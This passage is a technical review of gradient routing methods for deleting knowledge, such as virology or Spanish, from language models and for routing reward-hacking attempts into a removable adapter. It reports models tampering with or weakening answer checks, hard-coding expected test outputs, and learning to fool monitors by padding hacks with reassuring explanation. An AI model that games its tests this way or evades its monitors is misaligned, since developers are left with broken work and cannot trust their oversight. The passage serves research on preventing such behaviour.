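CAFT, preventative steering and BLOCK-EM treat every training example alike. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), lets the developer choose which parameters each example can update. Unwanted examples update only a small part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. Researchers have mostly used the method while training models from scratch, to remove knowledge of a subject such as virology. Using it in fine-tuning is harder because a trained model already holds much of what the developer wants to confine.

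### Masking the gradient

In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient at any point v in the network is a sum over the later points u that use v's output. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α, which can differ from one example to the next:

G(v) = Σ α(v,u) × G(u) × ∂u/∂v

Here G(v) is the routed gradient of the loss at v, and G equals 1 at the loss. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along one path for one example, so the weights behind it learn nothing from that example through that path. The forward pass doesn't change, so the model still uses all its parameters to make the prediction.

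In code, this takes one line per layer:

output = m × act + (1 − m) × stopgrad(act)

The method replaces a layer's activation, act, with m · act + (1 − m) · stopgrad(act), where m is the mask and stopgrad keeps a value unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. The two terms always add up to act, so the mask doesn't change the output, but it multiplies the gradient flowing back by m.

For example, suppose a model predicts (a + b)x, where a is the part to keep, b is the removable part, and both start at 0. An ordinary example has x = 1 and a correct answer of 1. An unwanted example has x = 2 and a correct answer of 4. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for each parameter is −2x times the amount by which the prediction falls short. The mask stops the unwanted example's gradient from updating a, and the learning rate is 0.05.

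| | a (kept) | b (removable) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient from the ordinary example | −2 | −2 |
| Gradient from the unwanted example | 0 (−16 without the mask) | −16 |
| Value after one step | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Without the mask, both parameters would have risen to 0.9. With it, deleting b leaves a = 0.1, the value a would have reached in this step if trained on the ordinary example alone.

After this step, the model correctly predicts 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 for the ordinary example, so training on it no longer changes a. Deleting b would cut the prediction to 0.1. Deletion can therefore damage abilities that the developer wanted to keep, because the kept part has come to rely on the removable part.

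### Expand, route and ablate

Cloud's group applied gradient routing to language models in three steps. First, the developer adds new neurons to chosen layers. Then, when training on unwanted text, the developer lowers the learning rate for the original neurons in those layers to route the learning to the new ones. The rate is sometimes set below zero, which pushes the original neurons away from fitting that text. Finally, the developer ablates (deletes) the new neurons and trains the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

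The group's simplest demonstration of routing used handwritten digits. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, turned each image into 32 numbers. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate decoder trained on the second half alone could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was nearly constant. Training an autoencoder on only one group of digits doesn't produce such a clean split, because it also encodes the other group well enough to reconstruct it.

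A test on children's stories came closer to a practical use. The researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model and used expand, route and ablate to try to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. They varied the share of these stories that were labelled and treated the unlabelled ones as ordinary. They compared the method with data filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. When every forest story was labelled, the effect of filtering was the hardest to undo. When some labels were missing, expand, route and ablate removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. However, it also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

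The largest model in the paper had 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on biology papers from a test of hazardous knowledge and by 1.939 on general web text. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, and tried to restore the lost knowledge by retraining it on two of the biology papers. Afterward, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on the biology papers and 0.032 above it on general text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation only lowered the biology figure to 0.171, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

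The repair may explain part of the apparent selectivity in these final numbers, because training on general text would restore performance on general text most, whichever neurons the researchers had deleted. Deleting the same number of unrouted neurons and repairing the model in the same way would show how much of the selectivity came from routing. Two papers are also very little text for a serious attempt to recover the knowledge.

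### Absorption

The main argument for routing over filtering is that labels are usually incomplete, and that routing the labelled examples also affects the unlabelled ones. Cloud's group calls this absorption: parameters trained on labelled examples take up the learning from related unlabelled ones. Their explanation has three steps:

1. Routing a limited set of examples to one part of the network creates features there that are useful for a wider range of data.
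2. These features also contribute to the model's predictions on related examples that nobody labelled, and so reduce the errors on them.
3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network doesn't learn the same features.

A variant of the toy model shows how this could work. Suppose the model predicts a + b for every unwanted example and the correct answer is 1. If training on labelled examples has raised b to 0.8 and left a at 0, the error on an unlabelled example is 0.2. Training on unlabelled examples then updates both parameters equally, so they finish at a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Ordinary training from zero would have taken both to 0.5. The reasoning is the same as for preventative steering, with b in place of the added vector.

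The order of the data matters in this model. If the unlabelled examples came first, a would reach 0.5 before b specialised. Including b in the prediction also matters. If the model used only a on unlabelled examples, a would rise to 1.

Some evidence supports the first step. When training a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues let the gradient from the word "California" pass through only one entry of the residual stream in 13 layers. That entry became associated with California, but also with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. Adding to the entry made the model write about California. The entry therefore represented a wider concept than "California" alone, but the result does not show that the rest of the network lacked that concept.

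The second step explains why an older method, DEMix, failed on the forest stories. DEMix gives labelled forest stories and all other stories separate expert networks, and only one expert is active at a time. When any labels were missing, deleting the forest expert improved the model's predictions on forest stories. The absorption argument predicts this result, because the forest expert never helped to predict the unlabelled stories. But DEMix also gives the forest expert much less data than the other one, which may also have contributed to the failure. *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda by developers of gradient routing, warns that the method would fail in the same way if a gate switched off the removable part on unwanted data.

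Several findings would count against absorption. If unlabelled examples changed the kept weights as much as they do in ordinary training, the third step would be false. If a model trained with the removable part switched off on unlabelled data did just as well after deletion, the second step would be unnecessary. If routing merely made the whole model worse, absorption would not be needed to explain its poor predictions on unwanted data. Later experiments partly test these possibilities.

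### Masking parameters instead of activations

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced selective gradient masking (SGTM), a version of gradient routing that fixes two weaknesses in the original.

One weakness of blocking the gradient at an activation is that this also distorts the gradient for earlier weights. Suppose that raising an early weight by 1 lowers the output by 3 through a kept neuron and raises it by 1 through a removable one. The net effect is −2. If a mask blocks the gradient at the kept neuron, the computed gradient includes only the +1, so training moves the weight in the wrong direction.

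The other weakness is that unwanted data can still update the outgoing weights of the kept neurons. Each neuron has incoming weights, which determine its activation, and outgoing weights, which carry the activation into the residual stream. The gradient for an outgoing weight depends on the activation's value but doesn't flow back through the activation, so a mask at the activation doesn't block it.

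SGTM calculates the full gradient for each labelled unwanted example, then sets the entries for kept parameters to zero just before the update. In the example above, the early weight gets the correct gradient for its effect of −2 if it is removable, and doesn't change if it is kept.

SGTM also addresses the kept part's reliance on the removable part. For examples the developer is confident are ordinary, it sets the removable parameters to zero during the forward pass, so the kept part must learn to predict those examples without them. All remaining examples, including any unlabeled unwanted ones, train the whole model as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets the removable parameters to zero.

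### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov's group first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. The removable part of each layer had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons. SGTM removed more Spanish and damaged English less than the original form of gradient routing, whatever share of the Spanish stories the researchers left unlabelled. It also removed more Spanish than filtering whenever any labels were missing, although filtering left the model better at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM's final loss on English was about the same as the filtered model's loss after 80% of its training.

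The researchers also measured how much unlabelled Spanish leaked into the kept part. In one run, 20% of the Spanish data, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. This result is the paper's most direct support for absorption. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The true leakage may be higher, because deleting part of a network can make some words extremely improbable, which inflates the loss and makes the model seem to know less Spanish than it does. The researchers corrected for this in their other tests on this dataset but not in this one.

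Their gradient measurements are less conclusive. They took a model trained with perfect labels and measured how strongly each test story would change its two parts if nothing were masked. Spanish stories affected the removable part much more than English stories did, as the first two steps of the absorption argument suggest. But Spanish stories affected the kept part almost as strongly as English ones did, whereas the third step suggests only a weak effect. The researchers propose that the direction of these updates matters more than their size, which is plausible but untested.

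A second experiment tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the text, as labeled by Wikipedia's topic classifier. The comparison included a weak filter that removed only the biology articles, a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text.

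The table gives the harm to other knowledge as a share of training compute. A value of 10% means that ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 10% less compute. The last column shows how much biology text the researchers needed to bring each model up to the level of one trained on all the data.

| Method | Cost on general subjects | Cost on related subjects | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
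|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 6% (5% in another passage) | 38% | 92 million |
| RMU | not reported | not reported | 13 million |

Both filters improved performance on general subjects because the researchers used the saved compute to train on more text about those subjects. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. The original method of masking activations was much less efficient on this task. The model trained with it ended with about the same losses that the weakly filtered model had reached after 20% of training.

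SGTM's removal was about seven times harder to reverse than RMU's, but no harder than the strict filter's. Some of that durability might come from SGTM's weaker general knowledge. Compared with filtered models stopped early at the same general loss, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so SGTM had probably removed part of the knowledge only superficially.

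Much of the biology never entered the removable part either. Even before deletion, the model had learned only as much biology as ordinary training would have taught it with 15% of the compute. The removable part, one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, may have been too small to learn the subject. This weak learning doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to remove the knowledge, but it is a concern for absorption, because a removable part that predicts biology badly leaves more error for the rest of the network to correct. A version with a larger removable part and less strict masking learned much more biology and still lost most of it on deletion.

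### Routing in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They wanted to train one model and then switch off different subjects for different users. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. In their main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

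GRAM's masking is looser than SGTM's. A batch of virology text always updates the virology module, and half the time it also updates the shared weights. The method therefore relies on something like absorption even when every label is correct. In one in five batches of ordinary text, a randomly chosen module is also active, which teaches the shared weights to work with or without it.

With complete labels, GRAM did about as well as training a separate filtered model for each set of subjects, using one-fifth of the total training compute. A simpler method also did about as well. It trains a model on ordinary text alone, freezes it, and then trains a LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. GRAM was clearly better when only half of the data had labels. After deletion, it predicted the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both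 filtering and LoRA. No method could realistically reach 0%, because ordinary text also teaches general language skills that help with these subjects.

The method's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. The half-labelled result is good evidence that routing can make up for missing labels, but it doesn't show how. Roland's group says absorption still needs direct investigation, and that nobody knows whether later fine-tuning would strengthen or weaken the separation.

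### Why fine-tuning is harder

Routing works by controlling where a model first learns something. *Selective modularity* points out that routing therefore has less room to work in fine-tuning, when the model's internal structure is already largely fixed. In the toy model, a pretrained network might start with a = 1 and b = 0. It already predicts the unwanted data perfectly, so b learns nothing from that data and deleting it has no effect.

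Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, provide some evidence that starting SGTM late makes separation harder. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training, and measured how far apart each model's activations on biology and other text were. The largest jump came between 40% and 60%, and the models with 40% or less separated the subjects much less. A late start also meant fewer steps with SGTM, so the experiment can't show whether timing or total exposure mattered more. All six models were still in their original training, and a finished model may be harder to change.

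Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to move knowledge that a finished model already had. In October 2026, their paper *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* introduced REX, which works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. REX has four main steps:

- It copies the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most relative to general text, and weakens the originals.
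- During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts. The copies are switched off for general text.
- Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere.
- The developer deletes the copies, then applies RMU to what remains.

The researchers tested REX on three open-weight models: Intern-S2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. 

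The clearest test of masking used Intern-S2 and a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. The table gives the accuracy before and after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instruction data. The researchers had removed the life-science material from this data.

| Treatment of Intern-S2 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 84.5% |
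| Gradient masking alone, then deletion | 68.4% | not reported |
| REX without RMU | 64.3% | not reported |
| RMU alone | 33.3% | 81.0% |
| Full REX, fine-tuned without the copies | 29.6% | 64.6% |
| Full REX, fine-tuned with the copies and then deleted | 29.6% | 55.0% |

Masking alone preserved about three-quarters of the model's above-chance accuracy. It stopped hazardous text from updating the original experts but did not remove the knowledge already stored in them. The other parts of REX's relocation procedure helped only a little, and RMU accounted for most of the initial drop. The effect of deletion did depend on which experts were deleted, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left accuracy at 78.9%.

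The last two rows are more relevant to fine-tuning. In both, the same cleaned model was fine-tuned without gradient masks. Putting the copies back during fine-tuning and deleting them afterwards reduced the recovery of hazardous knowledge by 9.6 percentage points, and by 20.2 points in Qwen3.5. This is the expected result of absorption, because the copies already supplied the knowledge, which left less training signal for the other weights to relearn it. Riché and colleagues' inoculation adapters work in much the same way. But only a developer who still has the copies can use this method. Anyone else who fine-tunes the released model must do so without them, as in the first of these two rows, where accuracy rose to 64.6%.

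REX also removed a lot of legitimate knowledge. On biology and health subjects in a general exam, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after full REX and 85.8% after RMU alone, while scores on other subjects differed by one point.

Blocking a new trait should be easier than removing old knowledge, since the developer only has to confine what fine-tuning adds. *Selective modularity* suggests sending new learning to an added module, and LoRA makes this simple because the developer can train one adapter to keep and another to delete. But in emergent misalignment, every example of bad medical advice can teach both the narrow lesson and the broad one. Routing assigns each example as a whole, so sending it to the removable adapter would lose both lessons, and letting it update the kept adapter would block neither. CAFT may be able to separate the lessons within a single example because it works on directions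 in the model's activations.

Routing is better suited to data in which only some examples show the unwanted behaviour. Reinforcement learning often produces such data, since a model may solve some tasks honestly and cheat on others. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) route the attempts that a monitor flags as cheating into a removable adapter.

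## Routing reward hacking into removable parameters

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that developers reward what they can measure, such as passing tests, instead of what they want, such as working code. A model that passes the tests without writing working code earns the same reward, and reinforcement learning then makes this behavior more common.

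Developers often run a monitor during training to flag attempts that look like cheating. The monitor might be a keyword search, a probe or another language model. Gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), which Ward and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses the monitor to decide which parameters an attempt can update, and leaves the reward unchanged.

### Putting the monitor in the reward

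The more obvious approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every flagged attempt. This works well if the monitor catches every hack, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found with an arithmetic game in *Countdown-Code*. The model has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It also gets the code that checks its answer, and can tamper with that code.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated more than 96% of the time. Penalising every hack kept the rate below 20%, and the model continued to improve at the real game. Inoculation prompting also suppressed cheating, but the model got worse at the game early in training and only partly recovered. Detection was easy here because cheating always meant altering one of the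 supplied files, which a simple file comparison would reveal.

Real monitors make mistakes, and random mistakes do much less harm than systematic ones. Suppose a hack gets a reward of 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if the monitor flags it. If the monitor misses 10% of hacks at random, a hack gets 0.1 on average, which is probably less than an honest attempt gets. If it misses 10% because it can't recognise one kind of hack, that kind always gets 1, and the model will eventually find it during training.

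Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole in the grading, with ten runs per condition. When the penalty came from a probe or a language-model judge, the model still learned to hack in most runs. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as the real monitors or better, although the real monitors were at least as accurate before training began.

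The model had learned to evade the real monitors. Its hacks came with more explanation and other reassuring material, which made the judge less likely to flag them. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs the researchers examined, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. A developer who added a new judge afterwards would therefore have missed many of the same hacks. When the monitor was a probe, the model first used hacks that the probe already failed to recognise, and later its activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score.

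A better penalty can avoid much of this. Wong and colleagues made the monitor more sensitive, used a more capable judge and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. In a medical chat task, this lowered the rate at which the model agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses by 23 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, without reducing performance. In a biography-writing task, it lowered the rate of hallucination by 86 points, though a probe-based version lowered it by only 9. Ward's group compared GRAFT with a simpler penalty and varied only the penalty's size, so their experiments don't show whether GRAFT would beat a carefully designed penalty.

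### How GRAFT works

GRAFT starts from a finished model and freezes its weights. Training then has five parts:

1. The developer adds two equally large sets of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Their output weights start at zero, so at first they have no effect.
2. The model attempts each task several times with both adapters switched on, and every attempt gets its usual reward.
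3. The monitor reads the attempts. Those it doesn't flag update both adapters. Those it flags update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient.
4. Alongside this, the model practises "anchor" tasks with only the retain adapter switched on, and these attempts update only that adapter. Ideally, the anchor tasks offer no opportunity to cheat.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

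For Qwen3-8B, each adapter had 64 neurons per layer, and the two together added about 0.7% to the model's parameters.

The doubling keeps the monitor from indirectly penalising the hacks it detects. An unflagged attempt moves two sets of weights towards a successful behaviour, but a flagged one moves only one, so without doubling, training would reinforce a detected hack about half as strongly as an undetected one. The model would then gradually shift towards undetected hacks. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which would partly cancel the doubling, so Ward and colleagues calculated that size from the gradients before masking or doubling them.

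Using LoRA adapters for both parts separated the behaviours less well. Two LoRA adapters add their changes to the same weight matrix, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ were free to take any value, they would receive the same gradient, so every unflagged attempt would teach them the same thing. Low-rank adapters are more constrained, but the researchers expect a weaker form of the problem. Separate neurons compute their own activations and can specialise more easily.

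A small example shows how GRAFT's training signal differs from a penalty's. Suppose the model attempts a task four times, producing one hack that the monitor detects, one hack that it misses, and two honest failures. Both hacks earn a reward of 1 and both failures earn 0. The table gives each attempt's advantage, which is positive if training will make the attempt more likely.

| Attempt | No monitor | Penalty of 1 | GRAFT |
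|---|---|---|---|
| Detected hack | 1.00 | −0.58 | 1.33 (forget adapter only) |
| Undetected hack | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.33 |
| Each failure | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.67 |

The penalty discourages the detected hack but encourages the undetected one more strongly than before. With GRAFT, both hacks have the same advantage, so training doesn't push the model to switch from one to the other.

GRAFT's figures differ from the unmonitored ones because GRAFT subtracts the average reward of the unflagged attempts (1/3), while ordinary GRPO would subtract the average of all four (1/2). The advantages of the three attempts that update the retain adapter therefore add up to zero. With the ordinary average, they would add up to −1, and training would on balance push the retain adapter away from its recent behaviour.

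The example also shows a weakness, because the undetected hack still updates the retain adapter, just as it would if the developer had discarded the flagged attempts. If GRAFT does better than discarding them, it must be because the forget adapter is present during training.

### The arithmetic game with a partly blind monitor

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in the same arithmetic game. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, weakening the check, or changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor caught every replacement and nothing else. As in the original study, the model had first trained on solutions that included a few hacks, and it cheated 4.7% of the time before reinforcement learning began. The anchor tasks were ordinary programming problems from LeetCode, an interview practice site, and the model made 64 attempts at them for every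 1,024 attempts at the game.

Without any intervention, the model replaced the check on most attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed. With a penalty, it stopped replacing the check altogether but weakened it on about 26% of attempts. Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results. A developer who could see only the replacements would have thought the penalized model did not cheat. When the researchers ranked the methods other than GRAFT by what such a developer could measure, a model trained with a penalty came first, though it cheated 28% of the time.

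With both adapters on, the model trained with GRAFT replaced the check on up to 38% of attempts, but after the forget adapter was deleted, it cheated in any way on only 1.6%. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model on a version of the game with no way to cheat. The paper's appendix gives a slightly larger gap, 79.2% against 60.2%. These figures are averages over eight runs, compared with three for each alternative.

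In one control, training on the anchor tasks alone taught no cheating but barely improved the model at the game, so GRAFT's improvement came from practising the game itself. A second control used GRAFT without routing. Every attempt updated both adapters, and the researchers still deleted one at the end. This model solved as many problems as GRAFT's but cheated on about 22% of attempts. Deleting half of the new neurons was therefore not enough to prevent cheating, and most of the benefit came from using the monitor to choose what each half learned.

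### Preventative steering and inoculation prompting

The same experiment included preventative steering and inoculation prompting. Ward and colleagues computed the steering vector from attempts with and without cheating, and added it at the layer where it made the starting model cheat most. For inoculation prompting, they tried several prompts that asked for or permitted cheating and reported the best one. Both methods reduced cheating in the arithmetic game without eliminating it, and both left the model worse at the game than GRAFT did.

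The researchers also tested the trained models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, in a similar format with checks the model could edit. Each hack rate below is the total across the kinds of cheating they counted separately. The task scores measure how well the solutions pass the real tests.

| Training on the arithmetic game | HumanEval: hacks | HumanEval: task | LeetCode: hacks | LeetCode: task |
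|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| No intervention | 29.2% | 44.6% | 62.9% | 19.5% |
| Reward penalty | 7.4% | 70.7% | 39.3% | 25.5% |
| Preventative steering | 18.0% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 19.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 61.1% | 24.8% | 26.3% |
| GRAFT without routing | 3.0% | 72.5% | 24.5% | 29.0% |
| GRAFT | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |
| Anchor tasks only | 0.7% | 75.1% | 8.8% | 46.4% |

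Preventative steering protected the model less than inoculation prompting did on both tests, and it considerably reduced the model's programming ability. This may be partly because every problem in the arithmetic game offers a chance to cheat, so a vector that encourages cheating leaves the model with fewer honest solutions to learn from, and the cheating earns full reward.

Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers made cheating impossible on half of the problems and told the model so in the prompt, all the methods reached about the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT on cheating. GRAFT may therefore outperform inoculation prompting only in environments where a model can cheat almost everywhere. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the researchers tuned the learning rate for GRAFT, steering and the penalty but not for inoculation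 prompting.

The LeetCode comparison may also favor GRAFT, because its anchor tasks came from LeetCode and most of the alternatives had no such practice. Training on the anchor tasks alone gave the best scores on both tests. In the arithmetic game, however, GRAFT did about as well without anchor tasks as with them, solving 77.8% of problems and cheating on 0.4%, so extra practice can't explain its success there.

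### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, on six simple tasks such as sorting numbers and naming the country a city is in. In one, the model answers short questions about everyday objects. A correct answer earns 1, and on questions about colour, each of four emphatic words ("indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite") earns another 0.1. The monitor detects all of them except "indeed". Ordinary training produced answers full of "indeed" and "actually", and training with a penalty produced answers that consistently included "indeed".

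The other tasks had the same design. Each had a hack with a detectable and an undetectable form, and half of the prompts offered no reward for hacking. Penalising flagged attempts and removing them from the training data each nearly eliminated the detectable form but left much of the undetectable one. GRAFT had the lowest hack rates overall, and the models still outperformed the starting model on the tasks.

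The method differed slightly from the one used in the arithmetic game. The researchers struggled to design separate anchor tasks for such a weak model, so they used the same task with only the retain adapter on and penalised attempts that the monitor flagged. These anchor attempts made up a fifth of the total, so the monitor did affect the reward for part of the training. A further test used the prompts that offered no reward for hacking as anchors, with no penalty. The final models still didn't hack, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt. But training on those prompts also teaches the task directly, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement on the task came from the anchors.

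They then weakened the monitor so that it caught only 50%, 25% or 10% of the hacks it had caught before. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every level, and in many cases it still reduced hacking considerably at 10%. But it often left the model worse at the task than the penalty did.

### Learning from recorded attempts

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies recorded attempts and doesn't explore. The data came from Terminal Wrench, a collection of long programming tasks that stronger models had attempted, sometimes honestly and sometimes by exploiting flaws in the grading. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on equal numbers of honest and cheating attempts. They labelled a random 20% of the cheating attempts and routed them to the forget adapter. About 44% of the remaining, unlabelled attempts were cheating. A random 1% of the unlabelled attempts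 served as anchors, so the anchor data also contained cheating.

The models were tested on 99 new tasks with exploitable grading. In one condition, a prompt told the model to look for ways to pass without doing the work. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on roughly 30% of tasks, while the model trained by GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%. GRAFT's model with routing never cheated, and it solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on filtered data.

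Without that prompt, GRAFT showed no clear advantage. Nearly every method cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, including GRAFT without routing, which also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. The researchers trained only one model per method, and finding no cheating in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The labels covered a random sample of the cheating attempts, whereas a real monitor would probably miss particular kinds of cheating, which is the harder problem tested in the reinforcement-learning experiments.

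GRAFT's model cheated less than the untrained model when asked to cheat, which is odd because the rate should have stayed near 30% if GRAFT only kept the retain adapter from learning to cheat. Perhaps the forget adapter, with its doubled updates, made cheating too likely during training, and the retain adapter learned to counteract it to fit the honest attempts. Preventative steering can overshoot in the same way when the added vector is too strong. This effect might not always be desirable, since a security team might have good reason to ask a model to cheat. The researchers point out that a model that won't cheat when told to is failing to follow instructions.

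### Why undetected hacks can disappear too

The retain adapter receives updates from every hack that the monitor misses. How much it learns from them depends roughly on a product:

learning = (number of undetected hacks) × (size of each update) × (share that reaches the retain adapter)

For instance, 100 undetected hacks with updates of size 1, split equally between the adapters, would give 100 × 1 × 0.5 = 50. Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms that would each reduce a different factor.

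**Less exploration** would reduce the number of undetected hacks. If the model already earns full reward from a detected hack, it has little to gain by discovering another. If only 4 undetected hacks occurred, the total would fall from 50 to 2. This explanation fits the arithmetic game well, since the model kept replacing the check and never tried the other kinds of cheating. But it can't explain the Terminal Wrench result, because the training data there were fixed. It also doesn't fit those small environments where the model produced undetectable hacks throughout training.

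**Inoculation** would reduce the size of each update. Once the forget adapter has learned to cheat in detectable ways, it may also make undetectable hacks more likely, which would leave less error for those hacks to correct. Inoculation adapters rely on the same effect, and Ward's group trained one on the labelled Terminal Wrench attempts for comparison. GRAFT did better, so the effect of a fixed adapter probably doesn't fully explain its result. This is only modest evidence, because each method was run once. It also doesn't rule out inoculation by an adapter that keeps learning, since that adapter might supply the trait better as training continues.

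**Absorption** would reduce the retain adapter's share of each update, because an undetected hack would mostly strengthen the forget adapter's existing features for cheating. If 90% of each update went to the forget adapter, the retain adapter's total would fall from 50 to 10. The direct evidence for absorption is weak. In exploratory tests on the small environments, Ward's group didn't find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had seen with Spanish text.

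Inoculation and absorption both require the forget adapter to learn something broader than the detected hack. The LeetCode test provides some evidence that it does. With both adapters on, GRAFT's model cheated on 39.6% of those problems, mostly by writing the visible test's expected answers into its solution. It couldn't have learned this trick from the arithmetic game, which has no hidden tests. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%, slightly below the starting model's.

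However, this broader lesson mostly didn't carry over to formats that looked less like the training tasks. In four of the five such formats tested, the model with both adapters on cheated about as often as the starting model. The adapter seems to have learned to cheat in settings similar to training. That may be enough for GRAFT, because the undetected hacks that matter occur in the same setting as the detected ones.

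### When routing fails

In those four formats, deleting the forget adapter made the model 3 to 7 percentage points worse at the tasks. Honest attempts update both adapters, so some of the useful skill can end up in the one the developer deletes. This may be one reason GRAFT's models were often worse at the small tasks than models trained with a penalty.

A false alarm would add to the loss, because it sends an honest attempt entirely to the forget adapter. Ward and colleagues varied how many hacks the monitor missed but not how often it flagged honest work. Wong and colleagues got better results from their penalties by making the monitor more sensitive, which produces more false alarms. GRAFT might instead need a less sensitive monitor. The reinforcement-learning experiments used simple rules as monitors, so nobody yet knows how GRAFT would work with a language-model judge.

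Anchor training protects against a more severe failure, in which the retain adapter comes to depend on the other adapter and performs poorly without it. This may happen because, before deployment, the model runs with the retain adapter alone only on anchor tasks. Without these tasks, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six small environments and below the starting model's level in another. Leaving them out did no measurable harm in the arithmetic game, although the researchers suspect that longer training would have made them necessary there too.

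Developers may struggle to supply anchor tasks without loopholes, since being able to recognise such tasks reliably would solve much of the original problem. Easier tasks might work if people can check them thoroughly. In supervised fine-tuning, a little cheating in the anchor data seems tolerable because the data don't change. Reinforcement learning is riskier because any cheating that earns reward on an anchor task strengthens the retain adapter's tendency to cheat, which leads to more cheating in later attempts.

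GRAFT also fails when the model stops attempting honest work. In one version of the sorting task, the researchers removed the instruction that made it easy to recognise prompts where hacking was not rewarded, and the model then tried to hack on every prompt. This left no honest attempts for the retain adapter to learn from, and GRAFT could not encourage any because it leaves the reward unchanged. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest work worthwhile on more of the prompts.

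Finally, the forget adapter may learn too little from the detected hacks about the undetected ones. In the addition task, the researchers swapped the two groups, so that the monitor caught only the forms it had previously missed. GRAFT's model then hacked about 60% of the time. A similar swap in two other tasks did little harm, perhaps because the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks. A developer can't easily tell in advance which case applies, because that would take examples of the hacks the monitor misses.

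Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors could combine routing with a penalty by using some monitors in the reward and others for routing. For example, a file comparison that is very hard to fool could safely set a penalty, while a judge that the model might learn to deceive would only determine which adapter to update.

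## Measuring whether the intended task was learned

When researchers report that a method causes no degradation, they may mean any of five measurements:

- Training loss, measured with the intervention switched on.
- Accuracy on held-out items, such as new medical questions in the same style as the training questions.
- Spread of the wanted trait to new kinds of input. A model that learns to answer medical questions in French might also answer cooking questions in French.
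- General knowledge, usually the score on MMLU.
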